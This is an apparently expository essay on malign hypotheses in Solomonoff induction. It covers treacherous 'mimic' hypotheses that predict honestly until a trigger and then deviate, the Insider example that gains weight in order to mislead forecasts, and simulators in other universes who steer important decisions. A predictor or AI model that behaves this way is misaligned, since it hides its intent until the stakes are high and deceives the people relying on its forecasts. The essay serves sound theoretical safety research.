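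On her assumptions, the learner can safely follow a lead of more than ε, because the same side would still be ahead if all the malign hypotheses were removed. Early on, the learner asks a question only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the surviving weight. This can happen about log₂(1/ε) times before the surviving weight is down to around ε. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, so about ε/δ more questions are enough. If ε is 2^−20 and δ is 2^−30, that allows for about 20 questions early on and about 1,000 later. In Christiano's case, ε is close to 1 and δ is 1/N, so the learner may still need about N questions.

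Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions when the human's actions can be predicted with certainty. For a human who acts partly at random, he expected the number to grow with the square of ε/δ, because a treacherous hypothesis could then make small, hard-to-detect changes to the probabilities. He was less optimistic about the ratio itself, and thought there was a significant probability that it is 2^100 or more. At that size, even linear growth would require about 10^30 questions.

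## Can full hypotheses do what abstainers do?

Every hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture is full, so none can explicitly abstain. But a sleeping specialist keeps the same weight it would have if it had copied the mixture's forecast. A full hypothesis that could reproduce that forecast would therefore abstain in effect. Whether any hypothesis can do this depends on what the hypotheses can compute.

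### Sleeping once, and going back to sleep

No program can compute Solomonoff's mixture exactly, but a program can approximate it from below. The program runs all other programs in parallel, and whenever one of them prints a string that begins with x, it adds that program's weight to a running estimate of M(x), the mixture's probability for x. The estimate never falls, and it converges to M(x), but nobody can tell how far it still has to rise. Functions that a program can approximate this way are called lower semicomputable. Solomonoff's mixture covers every hypothesis whose probabilities for whole strings are lower semicomputable. This class is somewhat larger than the class of computable hypotheses, because no program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else.

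A forecast is harder to approximate than the probability of a whole string. The mixture's forecast that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x). As the estimates improve, the numerator and the denominator both rise, so the quotient can move either way. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) concludes that the forecasts are only limit computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value but can't detect when they have settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) adds that no program can approximate them steadily from below or from above.

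An abstainer that wakes only once doesn't need the forecasts. Suppose it copies the mixture until a program recognises the trigger in the data, and then follows a computable rule. It gives probability M(x) to a string x that hasn't reached the trigger. If a history h ends at the trigger and a continuation y follows, it gives the whole string probability M(h) times the rule's probability for y after h. A program can approach both probabilities from below, so this is one of the full hypotheses in Solomonoff's mixture. Its weight stays constant before the trigger because it gives every history up to then the same probability as the mixture does. Its description needs only the trigger, the rule and a fixed number of extra bits.

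Going back to sleep is the hard part. Suppose the hypothesis wakes after h, predicts the bit b, and should then copy the mixture again. Its probability for h, then b, then a continuation y would have to be

M(h) × (rule's probability for b after h) × M(hby)/M(hb)

and now there is a division by M(hb). When the estimate of M(hb) rises, the estimate of the whole product can fall, so this method no longer approaches it from below. A specialist that keeps waking and going back to sleep needs a new division each time. Solomonoff's mixture therefore has room for a deviator, which needs to wake only once, but not in general for an honest expert on part of the data, which needs to wake again and again.

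### Rules that cover part of the data

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked whether Solomonoff's mixture can learn a rule that covers only some of the data, a question that had been open for six years. Their example is a sequence in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. A person could easily learn to predict the even bits. The same problem arises in classification, for example when pictures of handwritten characters alternate with their labels. A fairly simple rule may connect each label to its picture even if no program could generate the pictures. Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't apply because it requires the whole sequence to come from a computable process.

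The answer depends on whether the mixture is normalised. Its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than one because some programs halt or get stuck in a loop, and the missing probability acts as a chance that the sequence will end. Solomonoff proposed a normalised version, which divides both probabilities by their sum. Lattimore and colleagues prove that this version learns any computable rule that is right whenever it makes a prediction. If the rule predicts infinitely many bits, the forecasts for those bits converge to certainty, whatever the other bits are. The unnormalised version can fail even on the repeated bits. On a sequence they construct, it repeatedly gives a substantial probability to the sequence ending just before an even bit. The failure is mild, because the probability of the wrong bit still tends to zero.

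The same failure proves that Solomonoff's mixture lacks the specialist for this rule. That specialist would be a hypothesis that repeats the previous bit on even bits and copies the mixture's forecasts on odd bits. It would have the same loss as the mixture on odd bits and zero loss on even bits. If it belonged to the mixture with weight w, the basic guarantee would limit the mixture's total loss on even bits to ln(1/w), so the probability the mixture gives to the correct bit would have to converge to 1 on even bits. This doesn't happen on the constructed sequence, so the mixture doesn't contain the hypothesis.

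The proof of the positive result also bounds the weight of deviators. A program that breaks the rule for the first time at a given point must print the history so far and then the wrong bit. That wrong bit marks where the string ends, so the program can serve as a complete description of a finite string. Lattimore and colleagues use this to show that all such programs together weigh at most a constant times 2^−K(x), where x is the history. The programs that agree with the history have a total weight of M(x), and the ratio of M(x) to 2^−K(x) grows without limit. The share held by programs about to break the rule therefore shrinks to zero, even if no hypothesis in the mixture is true. But the proof doesn't show how fast the share shrinks, and it covers only rules that predict with certainty. Lattimore and colleagues left both gaps as open problems.

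### Hypotheses that consult the mixture

We could try to give the hypotheses more computing power with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. With an oracle that tells whether a program ever halts, a hypothesis could compute the forecasts of Solomonoff's mixture. But the mixture would then have to cover all the hypotheses that use the oracle, and none of them could compute the forecasts of this larger mixture. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the same thing happens with every deterministic oracle, because Putnam's argument still applies. A hypothesis that could compute the mixture's forecasts could always predict the bit that the mixture gives the lower probability, and the mixture's loss would then exceed its error bound.

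A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. It is asked whether a program, which may itself use the oracle, outputs a 1 with probability above some number p, given a certain history. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that queries the oracle on whether it is more likely to output one symbol than another, then outputs whichever one the oracle reports as less likely. Any definite answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs each symbol with probability exactly one half, which is the case in which the oracle may answer at random.

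*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) applied the idea to Solomonoff's mixture. The hypotheses in the reflective mixture are programs that give probabilities for the next bit and can query the oracle. If a program fails to halt, the oracle divides the missing probability between 0 and 1. The mixture is itself one of these programs, so any hypothesis can query the oracle about the mixture's forecast. It can check whether the forecast is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and keep halving the range. Twenty queries locate the forecast to within about a millionth. A hypothesis can thus copy the mixture, wake for a round and go back to copying, any number of times.

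Nobody could run the reflective mixture as it stands. Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program could approach their answers, but we could never tell how close it was.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked on assigning probabilities to unproved statements, saw the connection with sleeping experts. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he recalls noticing in November 2015 that hypotheses in the reflective mixture can avoid being judged on a given day by deferring to the average. Chiang and Wyeth later proved error bounds for this setting. In an update to their post, they acknowledged that the connection seemed to have been known before.

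The argument starts with the ordinary mixture. If the truth agrees with a simpler hypothesis for the first n bits, the mixture's expected excess loss over those bits is at most the length of the simpler hypothesis, up to a constant. If a truth of 1,000 bits agrees with a 100-bit rule for the first million observations, the bound for that stretch is 69 in natural logarithms instead of 693. In the world of grue emeralds, before the date, the mixture would predict well, and the length of "green" would bound its expected excess loss, up to a constant.

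Their second result applies the count of bits described earlier to a truth that switches between environments at certain times. In the ordinary mixture, each environment has to start without the earlier data when its turn comes. For hypotheses that a program can only approach from below, using that data would require the troublesome division again. In the reflective mixture, an expert can use all the data so far to predict its own stretch.

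The last proposition does not assume that there is a truth. For any sequence, the reflective mixture's total log loss exceeds the combined loss of the experts, each counted on its own stretch, by at most the same sum of bits plus a constant that depends on the choice of universal computer. If three experts take 50, 40 and 60 bits and the switching times take 30, the sum is 180 bits, or about 125 nats, so the mixture's total loss is at most about 125 nats above theirs, plus the constant.

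The proposition requires an expert for every stretch, so it concerns switching more than abstention. But the mixture is itself an allowed expert, and assigning it to a stretch amounts to having all the other experts abstain there. Chiang and Wyeth say the result extends easily to infinitely many switches that follow a simple pattern, but they don't write out the proof. They also don't prove that the ordinary mixture lacks the property, but infer from the negative result of Lattimore and colleagues that it fails for infinite switching.

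Kusum covers the infinite case. Any hypothesis that a program can compute from the reflective mixture's forecasts is already in the reflective class, and its prior weight is at least 2^−(k + c), where k is the length of the program in bits and c is a constant. So a rule for the even bits can be turned into a full hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the mixture's forecasts on odd ones. If k + c is 100 bits and the rule is never wrong, the mixture's total loss on the even bits is at most about 69 nats. It can therefore give the right bit a probability of one half or less on at most 100 even bits, whatever the odd bits are.

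The rule may also give probabilities, or just a range such as "between 0.6 and 0.8". Kusum shows that the mixture's forecasts then converge to the permitted range with probability one, provided the true probabilities stay within it. If the description again takes 100 bits, including the constant, the forecast is expected to miss the range by more than 0.1 in at most about 3,500 rounds over an infinite future. This answers the question about probabilistic rules for the reflective mixture, but the question remains open for the ordinary one.

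Kusum's argument applies equally to honest and dishonest rules. A program that copies the forecasts until a trigger and then predicts falsely is computable from them, just as the rule for the even bits is. The earlier comparison of the votes of abstainers and mimics relied on the assumption that the prior treats specialists and full hypotheses alike. In the reflective mixture, this is true up to a constant.

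### When no hypothesis is true

A mixture with no true hypothesis can fail on a simple pattern even without a deviator. *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, a post by cousin_it (2018), originally claimed that Solomonoff's mixture picks up any computable regularity. Vanessa Kosoy asked for the proof, and cousin_it withdrew the claim and gave an example of how smaller mixtures can fail.

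Suppose a mixture gives half its prior weight to the hypothesis that even bits are always 0 and odd bits are coin flips, and half to the hypothesis that odd bits are always 0 and even bits are coin flips. If the data are all zeros, each odd bit shifts weight to the second hypothesis, and each even bit shifts it back to the first. The mixture's probability that an even bit is 0 therefore stays at 2/3, even though the first hypothesis has half the prior weight and assigns this probability 1.

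In a comment on the same post, Garrabrant gives an example in which a hypothesis exploits this situation. Even bits are always 1, and odd bits follow no computable pattern. One hypothesis, Plain, predicts the even bits with certainty and gives each odd bit a probability of one half. A second hypothesis, Insider, predicts every odd bit and most even bits correctly, but now and then it gives a probability of 0.9 to an even bit being 0.

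Suppose Insider starts with 1/1,024 of Plain's weight. Each odd bit doubles Insider's weight relative to Plain's, because Insider assigns the bit probability 1 and Plain assigns it 1/2. After ten odd bits the weights are equal, and after twenty Insider's weight is 1,024 times Plain's. Insider then makes a false prediction on the next even bit, and does so again after every four further odd bits.

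| Odd bits so far | Insider ÷ Plain before the false prediction | Mixture's probability for the 1 that comes | Insider ÷ Plain after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,024 | 0.10 | 102 |
| 24 | 1,638 | 0.10 | 164 |
| 28 | 2,621 | 0.10 | 262 |

Each false prediction divides Insider's ratio by 10, and the next four odd bits multiply it by 16. Insider can therefore mislead the mixture on a quarter of all even bits forever and still gain weight, because it predicts the odd bits better than anything else in the mixture. A mimic can't do this, because no hypothesis gains weight relative to the truth in expectation.

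All the usual bounds hold throughout. In each cycle of four odd and four even bits, the mixture's loss is about 2.3, nearly all of it from one false forecast. Plain's loss is 2.8, because it guesses on the odd bits. The mixture therefore does better than Plain overall, as its guarantee requires, but in every cycle it is badly wrong about an even bit, which Plain predicts perfectly.

cousin_it objected that this is a complaint against Bayesian reasoning in general, not just against Solomonoff's mixture. Garrabrant agreed, but said that it applies only when the prior gives the real world probability zero. That exception covers a lot of ground. Every mixture that a computer could run leaves out some computable truths, and a learner much smaller than the world around it would be lucky to have the truth among its hypotheses.

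### A specialist for the even bits

Plain loses weight because it must forecast the odd bits, which it can't usefully predict. A specialist that is awake only on even bits, and always predicts a 1 there, avoids this loss. Its weight doesn't change while it sleeps, however well Insider does on the odd bits. Insider can still take weight from Plain on those bits, but their combined weight stays constant. Insider's gains from Plain can't make up for the weight it loses to the specialist on even bits.

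Suppose the specialist has a weight of 0.01 and Insider has practically all the rest by the time of its first false prediction.

| False prediction | Specialist's vote | Mixture's probability for the 1 that comes | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The losses add up to ln 100, or 4.6, the most that the specialist's bound allows for its waking rounds. Neither the source of the false predictions (Insider, a mimic or an abstainer) nor the time between them matters. On odd bits the specialist is asleep, so Insider still has nearly the whole vote and the forecasts are nearly perfect. The mixture therefore predicts both kinds of bit well, which none of its members does.

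Like the earlier bounds, this one doesn't restrict which forecasts can be bad. It also requires the mixture to include the right specialist. The reflective mixture contains one for every computable rule, but a rule with a long description starts with little weight, so the loss can be larger before the rule takes effect.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and his colleagues worked out in 2016, uses a market to give similar protection. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and Garrabrant notes that we can also apply it to sequences of bits. Its probabilities are the market's prices. A share in "the next even bit is 1" pays one dollar if the bit is 1, and traders can buy or sell at the current price or stay out. According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, the central requirement is that no trader with finite starting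 wealth can make unlimited gains by betting against the prices.

This requirement applies to a trader who buys only shares in even bits. If the price is $0.10 and the trader spends everything on shares, they end up with ten times as much money, just as the specialist's weight grows about tenfold relative to Insider's with each false prediction. If such prices kept returning, the trader's gains would have no limit, so the prices of shares in even bits must converge to one dollar, even if another trader has made a fortune on the odd bits. Garrabrant says that adding uncomputable hypotheses to logical induction wouldn't destroy its ability to learn predictable parts of the data, whereas adding Insider to an ordinary mixture does.

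The traders' bets have to vary continuously with the price. Consider a trader who buys a share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or more. Every price would leave this trader with a chance of profit, so no price could satisfy the requirement. If the bets vary continuously, there is some price at which the trader neither buys nor sells. Garrabrant recalls that his colleague Jessica pointed out the similarity to reflective oracles, where random answers at the exact threshold serve the same purpose. The requirement alone sets no deadline for the prices to become accurate, and cousin_it describes the convergence of logical induction as "uncomputably slow".

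Kusum proves that the reflective mixture's forecasts are calibrated on every sequence. This further safeguard doesn't depend on anyone recognising the pattern in the even bits. If the mixture makes forecasts near 0.1 infinitely often, those events happen about 10% of the time in the long run. In the example above, every even bit to which the mixture gave a probability of 0.1 was a 1. A hypothesis that raised such forecasts would gain weight without limit, so the reflective mixture can't go on making them. But Insider's errors could escape this test. For each false forecast of 0.1 on an even bit, Insider could also give a probability of 0.1 to nine odd bits that it can correctly predict to be 0. The forecasts would then be calibrated on average but wrong about the even bits, so the learner would still need the even-bit rule.

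### What is there to copy?

The definition of a mimic requires a truth to copy. Without one, a hypothesis can copy the mixture, as an abstainer does, or copy whichever hypothesis has predicted best so far. Insider instead beats all its rivals on part of the data and uses the weight it gains to mislead the mixture on another part. Calling it a mimic would understate the danger, because a mimic can't regain the weight it loses.

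We can restate the idea by comparing a deviator with a corrected copy of itself. Corrected Insider is Insider with its predictions for even bits replaced by a firm 1. The two make the same predictions except where Insider deviates, so the ratio of their weights stays constant between deviations, as it did for the mimic and the truth. Insider therefore gains nothing on the copy from the odd bits. Each false prediction by Insider multiplies the copy's weight relative to Insider's by 10. If the correction takes ten extra bits, the copy starts with 1/1,024 of Insider's weight, nearly catches up after three false predictions and is about ten times as heavy after four.

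This comparison protects the learner only if the corrected copy is in the mixture. Garrabrant similarly says that if Solomonoff's mixture does learn such patterns, it does so because its class of hypotheses is closed, not because of how the mixture combines them. A class is closed under an operation if applying the operation to a member always gives another member. Kusum's results show that the reflective class is closed under corrections of this kind, so if it contained Insider, it would also contain Corrected Insider. In Garrabrant's example, someone added Insider by hand and left out the corrected copy.

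A designer who adds a trained model to a mixture may do the same. The model might be excellent at most of its work but unreliable in one area, and there may be no version without that fault. A practical alternative to a corrected copy is then to add a specialist, which only has to predict well in that area. Banning abstention to keep deviators from waiting unseen would rule out this remedy and do nothing about mimics or hypotheses like Insider.

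If the corrected copy is in the mixture, the earlier arithmetic applies with the copy in place of the truth. The prior ratio is the deviator's weight divided by the copy's, and a simplicity prior gives more weight to whichever has the shorter description. In the example, the deviator's description was ten bits shorter because we built the copy by adding a correction to the deviator. A patched mimic has a longer description than its corrected copy, because the false prediction is the added part.

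## Can a hypothesis that copies the truth be simpler than the truth?

A patched mimic contains the truth's program plus an exception, so its prior ratio is below 1 except in a contrived, grue-like language. The prior ratios of all the patched mimics of one truth also sum to at most 1, because the weights of all possible exceptions do. Against patched mimics alone, the truth would therefore end up with at least half the weight. Mimics can take over the mixture only if some mimic has a shorter description than the truth. Only reasoning mimics could, which contain agents who work out the truth's forecasts in place of a copy of its program.

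Michael Cohen and Paul Christiano debated whether a hypothesis that copies the truth can be simpler than the truth in comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's 2021 post announcing his paper on imitation learning. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter.

### Cohen's argument

Cohen's reasoning has three premises:

1. A mimic predicts correctly until its trigger, so some part of its program must compute the truth's forecasts.
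2. The program must also decide when to deviate and what to predict then.
3. The part that computes the truth is simpler than the whole program.

The part of a mimic that computes the forecasts is also a hypothesis, so the mixture contains an honest predictor that is shorter than the mimic. For example, if a mimic takes 1,000 bits and 900 of them compute the forecasts, the honest predictor takes 900 bits and starts with 2^100 times the mimic's weight.

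Christiano rejected the third premise, because a subroutine can be longer than the program that contains it. A few lines of code can generate a million digits of pi and use them as a table, even though the table written out would be thousands of times longer than the code. In Christiano's own example, the true hypothesis simulates a human. A shorter program might contain that simulation as a subroutine by running some program X that outputs the simulation's code, and then running that code.

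An honest hypothesis could use the same trick. If an agent inside the mimic has found a compact way to predict the human, we could try to turn its method into a separate hypothesis that leaves out the agent. Christiano expected this answer, and said the hard part of the problem is whether this works. If it always worked, choosing the simplest model would be enough to avoid treacherous ones. Cohen said this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case he was wrong.

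### What the ratio depends on

The chain rule for description lengths makes the disagreement more precise. Write K(T) for the length of the truth and K(M) for that of the mimic. We can describe the two together by starting with either one, and the totals agree:

K(T) + K(M | T) = K(M) + K(T | M), up to a constant

The prior ratio r is 2 to the power K(T) − K(M), so

log₂ r = K(T | M) − K(M | T), up to a constant

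Here K(M | T) is the number of bits needed to build the mimic from the truth, and K(T | M) is the number needed to recover the truth from the mimic. The ratio exceeds 1 when recovering the truth takes more bits than building the mimic.

Recovering the truth from a patched mimic takes almost no bits, because we only have to remove the exception. Cohen's third premise amounts to assuming that recovery takes just as few bits for every mimic. But for a reasoning mimic, the instructions must specify where in the agent's calculations the honest forecast appears, and how to obtain it even when the agent has decided to output something else. If recovery takes 50 bits and building the mimic from the truth takes 20, r is 2^30, and the mimic ends up with all but about a billionth of the weight.

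Since K(M | T) can't be negative, the formula also limits r to at most about 2 to the power K(T | M). A mimic can therefore be much shorter than the truth only if extracting the honest forecasts from its program takes a long additional program.

### A hundred bits in a trillion

Christiano didn't claim to know which model would be shorter. But if the models take a trillion bits, he wouldn't be surprised if the intended one needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one, a difference of one ten-billionth of the total length. He would be more surprised if the two lengths agreed that closely, unless a system's skills were very cleanly separated from its values. A gap of 100 bits in the mimic's favour makes r about 10^30, so the error bound would allow about 100 bad forecasts even after the mixture had learned.

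Cohen said he hadn't thought of the gap as a percentage, and had imagined normally distributed noise in the number of bits. If the noise has a fixed size, a large gap is no more likely in a larger model than in a smaller one. But if the gap grows in proportion to length, even 0.01% of a trillion bits is 100 million bits, which would overwhelmingly favor either the truth or the hypothesis that copies it.

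Christiano also pointed out that such a mimic has many padded variants, and a learner may have to ask a separate question for each. The variants add little to the mimics' total weight, though, because each extra bit halves a variant's weight.

Cohen also tried a regress argument. Suppose the truth generates the data and a treacherous model ends up with more weight than the truth. If that treacherous model had generated the data instead, the same reasoning would imply a second treacherous model that outweighs the first, and so on. If each model has to be shorter than the last, the series must stop, so the reasoning can't hold for every possible truth.

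Christiano replied that the first treacherous model wins by replacing the simplicity prior with a better one and using it to infer the truth faster. There is no reason for this to work a second time. Suppose the truth takes 1,000 bits to describe under the simplicity prior. An agent takes 300 bits to describe, and its own prior gives the truth a weight of 2^−600. The agent loses up to about 600 bits while it learns, which brings its total to about 900 bits, so it ends up with about 2^100 times the truth's weight. This can happen only if extracting the agent's prior for honest use takes at least 100 more bits, because otherwise we could describe the truth through that prior in fewer than 1,000 bits.

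The two never agreed. Christiano thought Cohen's main view was clearly wrong in the limit, because agents that arise within simple physics would take it over. He thought it was probably wrong for smaller models too, but said that case needed more serious study. Cohen wasn't convinced that the agents could arise without meaningful overhead. Neither estimated the overhead, so they left open whether r is above or below 1.

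### A detour through another universe

The agents in simple physics come from the malign-prior argument, which Christiano published in 2016. It is the most detailed proposal for a mimic that is shorter than the truth. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* introduces the argument with an invented programming language that ignores any character not repeated ten times in a row, then runs what is left as Python. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put ordinary Python in a text string and run it with the command "exec". If the invented language had a safety feature that Python lacked, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass it.

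In the same way, the shortest program that reproduces our observations might simulate another universe. Xu compares four ways to predict what someone will type next. A program could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, the universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The simplicity prior ignores running time, so simulating the entire universe may take fewer bits than simulating one room, because the universe's initial state is simpler. But the program must also specify which tiny part of the universe to output, which may take many bits. In the fourth program, the inhabitants work out which observers use this prior for important decisions, and write those observers' data wherever they expect the program to read its output.

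Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The rule takes about 4 bytes in a favourable language, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life perhaps 8, and the instructions for reading the output about 2. Xu rounds the total up to 16 bytes and gives a range of 10 to 1,000. The observations that identify an important decision made with the mixture contain at least a million bytes. Comparing these figures seems to overstate the program's advantage, because 16 bytes specify a universe that may contain agents, but not which of the many possible observers those agents should imitate. The honest program must also account for the million bytes, so the relevant figure is the difference between the two programs' total lengths.

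The agents can gain some bits by specialising. Xu guesses that they would care about only one in a million to one in a billion universes (those whose version of the prior favours them) and only one in a thousand decisions. By predicting only in those cases, they could increase their weight there by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, or about 30 to 40 bits.

Xu also considers the objection that a predictor that turns malign must be more complicated than one that doesn't. Xu replies that the program describes a simple universe without specifying any malign turn, and the agents who evolve there choose to predict well and then to deviate. This answers Cohen's second premise, since the decision to deviate takes no extra bits. It doesn't establish how many bits it would take to recover the honest forecasts from the agents' universe.

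### Counting both sides

Wyeth at first thought that the simulation only added length. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025), a defence of an idealised agent that plans with Solomonoff's mixture, he called the simulation "a pure complexity penalty" on top of ordinary physics. Wei Dai replied by counting the bits, assuming for simplicity that both universes have the same laws.

| Part of the description | Our universe | A simulation of it |
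|---|---|---|
| Laws | the shared laws | the shared laws |
| Starting conditions | ours | the simulators' |
| Pointer | to our planet | to the simulation |

The simulators' technology doesn't appear in the table because it develops from their starting conditions. If the last two rows have similar lengths, a simulation has about as much weight as the real universe. Wei Dai concluded that a civilisation's trillion simulations would together far outweigh reality, if civilisations like ours often go on to run them.

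Wyeth accepts much of this in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, but denies in a comment that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one. Each simulation needs its own pointer, and the weights of all the pointers into a universe sum to at most 1. If the simulators put their first simulation at the location with the shortest pointer, every later one has a longer pointer and adds less weight.

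He also considers universes with different laws, and calls the simulators' universe Adversaria. The question then is whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits than the pointer to our planet. Wyeth had assumed that Adversaria would need the whole pointer too. But its inhabitants want to influence decision-makers, so they would simulate only planets with life. A program that simulates our universe directly isn't restricted to such planets, so it needs bits to specify that the observations don't come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust.

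The numbers in this table are invented to show how the count works.

| Bits needed for | Honest | Through Adversaria | Honest, using Adversaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our universe | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Adversaria and its output | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| The observer | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Recovering the honest forecast | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 700 | 670 | 680 |

In the first two columns, the mimic is 30 bits shorter than the honest program, so r would be about a billion. The third column reflects another of Wyeth's points. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so given its physics, a program can define "intelligence" in a few bits and use the definition to find our planet. An honest program could do this too, and then simulate our universe without letting the inhabitants of Adversaria interfere. A hypothesis is only as long as its shortest program, so the truth takes 680 bits and r falls to about 1,000.

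Wyeth concludes that the honest pointer can't be much longer than Adversaria's physics, which is the chain-rule limit on r applied to this case. This is only partly reassuring, because even a ten-bit advantage would give the mimic 99.9% of the weight.

Wyeth traces the problem to Solomonoff's mixture having no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the universe it predicts. People assume that anything predicting our universe is somewhere in it, probably near intelligent life. The mixture needs bits to specify this, and Adversaria can reduce the number needed.

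The mimic faces other obstacles. Adversaria must be simple but still evolve intelligent life, since a program with a built-in definition of intelligence could use it to point to us directly. Life must also evolve fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be too long, a problem Wyeth credits to Abram Demski. The inhabitants must care about influencing other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them. They may also need to coordinate with simulators in other universes, whom they can't easily model. Our universe must be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria's inhabitants would have to run far more simulations to include it. And we must be able to reason about Adversaria well enough for its inhabitants' plans to affect our decisions. Wyeth thinks that even if all these conditions held, Adversaria wouldn't have a drastically higher prior than the alternatives.

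### Can the agents find the output?

Cohen raised a different problem in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, which is that the inhabitants of a program can't observe what the program outputs. He imagines a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. Even if the inhabitants knew everything else about the machine, they would have no evidence favouring any one of the 3^80 (about 2^127) possible sets of output instructions. Guessing the right set would take about 127 bits, however intelligent they were.

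Christiano replied that the honest hypothesis has a similar complexity penalty, because very few output rules print exactly what one camera on Earth records. The agents can ignore the rules they can't control and try to satisfy many of the others at once, for example by building huge structures or producing particles of unprecedented energy. Christiano is confident that the rules they could control greatly outnumber those that read a particular camera. If a civilisation had only a 1% chance of making the attempt, that would add about 7 bits to the copying hypothesis's penalty.

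Cohen answered that agents who know nothing about the output can't do better than the prior distribution over output rules. He also objected that reasonable agents don't choose their goals by lottery, so the 7 bits account for irrational behaviour. Christiano's comparison with the camera seems right, because both hypotheses need an output rule. But the claim that controllable rules are far more common depends on intuitions about what simple programs would read, and nobody has counted them for a realistic physics.

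The agents also need enough computing power to predict how others will use the mixture. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses the objection that controlling the prior must therefore take much less computing power than using it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

### Would enough data remove the mimics?

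In a review of Xu's post, John Wentworth argued from the error bounds that the agents' plan fails in the long run. Given enough data from a computable world, no computable predictor does better than Solomonoff's mixture, so agents who sacrifice accuracy for influence eventually lose that influence. Wentworth concluded that the problem must disappear if the mixture is given enough data before anyone uses it to make a forecast, although nobody can calculate how much is enough.

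This works only for mimics whose triggers occur in that data, so it fails for a mimic that waits for the first forecast used in an important decision. Christiano replied that the agents could limit their deviations to important decisions where nobody learns the right answer. He agreed that the problem wouldn't matter if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from mistakes.

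Wentworth recognised that the guarantee doesn't cover worlds that depend on the mixture's own forecasts. Such a world contains something uncomputable, so it isn't among the hypotheses. He therefore saw malign hypotheses as a symptom of a more general difficulty with predictors that are part of the world, and expected that solving this difficulty would remove the malign hypotheses. Christiano doubted this and suspected that a mixture with a reflective oracle would have the same problem. Kusum's results partly support Christiano, since the reflective mixture contains dishonest rules as well as honest ones.

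For an agent that acts on its forecasts, more data may not help. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI, the agent Wyeth was defending, doesn't explore enough to correct a bias in its prior. For any computable policy, there is a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI stick to that policy. A mimic could have a similar effect by predicting disaster after every action except the one its agents prefer, since AIXI would never test those predictions.

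### The argument without description lengths

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without Solomonoff's prior. He imagines an honest oracle, a superintelligent system that only predicts the results of decisions. People ask it whether their president will approve, ten years later, of going to war with aliens or of giving in to their demands. Ordinary reasoning strongly favours war. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated oracles for every real one. It also concludes that the most likely simulators have values closer to the aliens'. They would make the simulated president approve if the oracle had advised giving in, and disapprove if it had advised war. The oracle therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in, and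 the real humans give in.

The hypothesis "I am in a simulation" is a mimic here because it fits everything the oracle remembers and differs from the truth only after the decision. Its ratio comes from the number of simulations, so the ratio can exceed 1 without any program being shorter than another. In Solomonoff's version, the simulators may run just one simulation, but at a location with a short description. Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are otherwise the same.

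Matolcsi gives two reasons why the oracle's answer is bad for the humans. The first is that simulations that use little compute may contain only the oracle, so the oracle should be more confident than the humans that it is in one. A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens can reasonably doubt that anyone would simulate his life in detail just to influence an oracle. The second, which he considers more important, is that the humans asked for a probability when they cared about expected value. A decision in the real universe affects much more than one in such a simulation. If there are a million simulated oracles for each real one, but the real decision affects a billion times as much, weighting by stakes reduces the ratio of simulated to real from a million to a thousandth.

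A ratio above 1 may also be correct, and perhaps we should believe we are in a simulation. Vanessa Kosoy argued that the ratio would be large only if our laws of physics were much easier to describe as part of a malign simulation, and that in that case we almost certainly live in one. Christiano objected that the simplest program that predicts well might reason about which parts of reality matter for its predictions, and that we needn't believe reality works that way. Kosoy later marked her argument as wrong.

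### Changing the prior

Kosoy came to agree with Christiano that a malign hypothesis can save many bits by explaining why the predictor finds itself at a moment worth attacking. The saving is in the "bridge rules", which connect a description of the physical world to the predictor's observations and include the pointer to the observer. She proposed a prior that makes these rules cheap for everyone. It builds each hypothesis in four steps:

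1. Draw a program from Solomonoff's prior to serve as the physics.
2. Choose a number of states, n, with probability roughly proportional to n^−(1 + α), where α is small enough to make very large numbers common.
3. Choose at random a machine with n internal states and no other memory.
4. Pass the program's output through the machine to produce the observations.

The second and third steps already allow for long bridge rules, so a hypothesis gains little from agents who would shorten them. Kosoy notes that the new prior differs from Solomonoff's only by a constant factor, which normally wouldn't matter, but the malign hypotheses' advantage is also only a constant factor.

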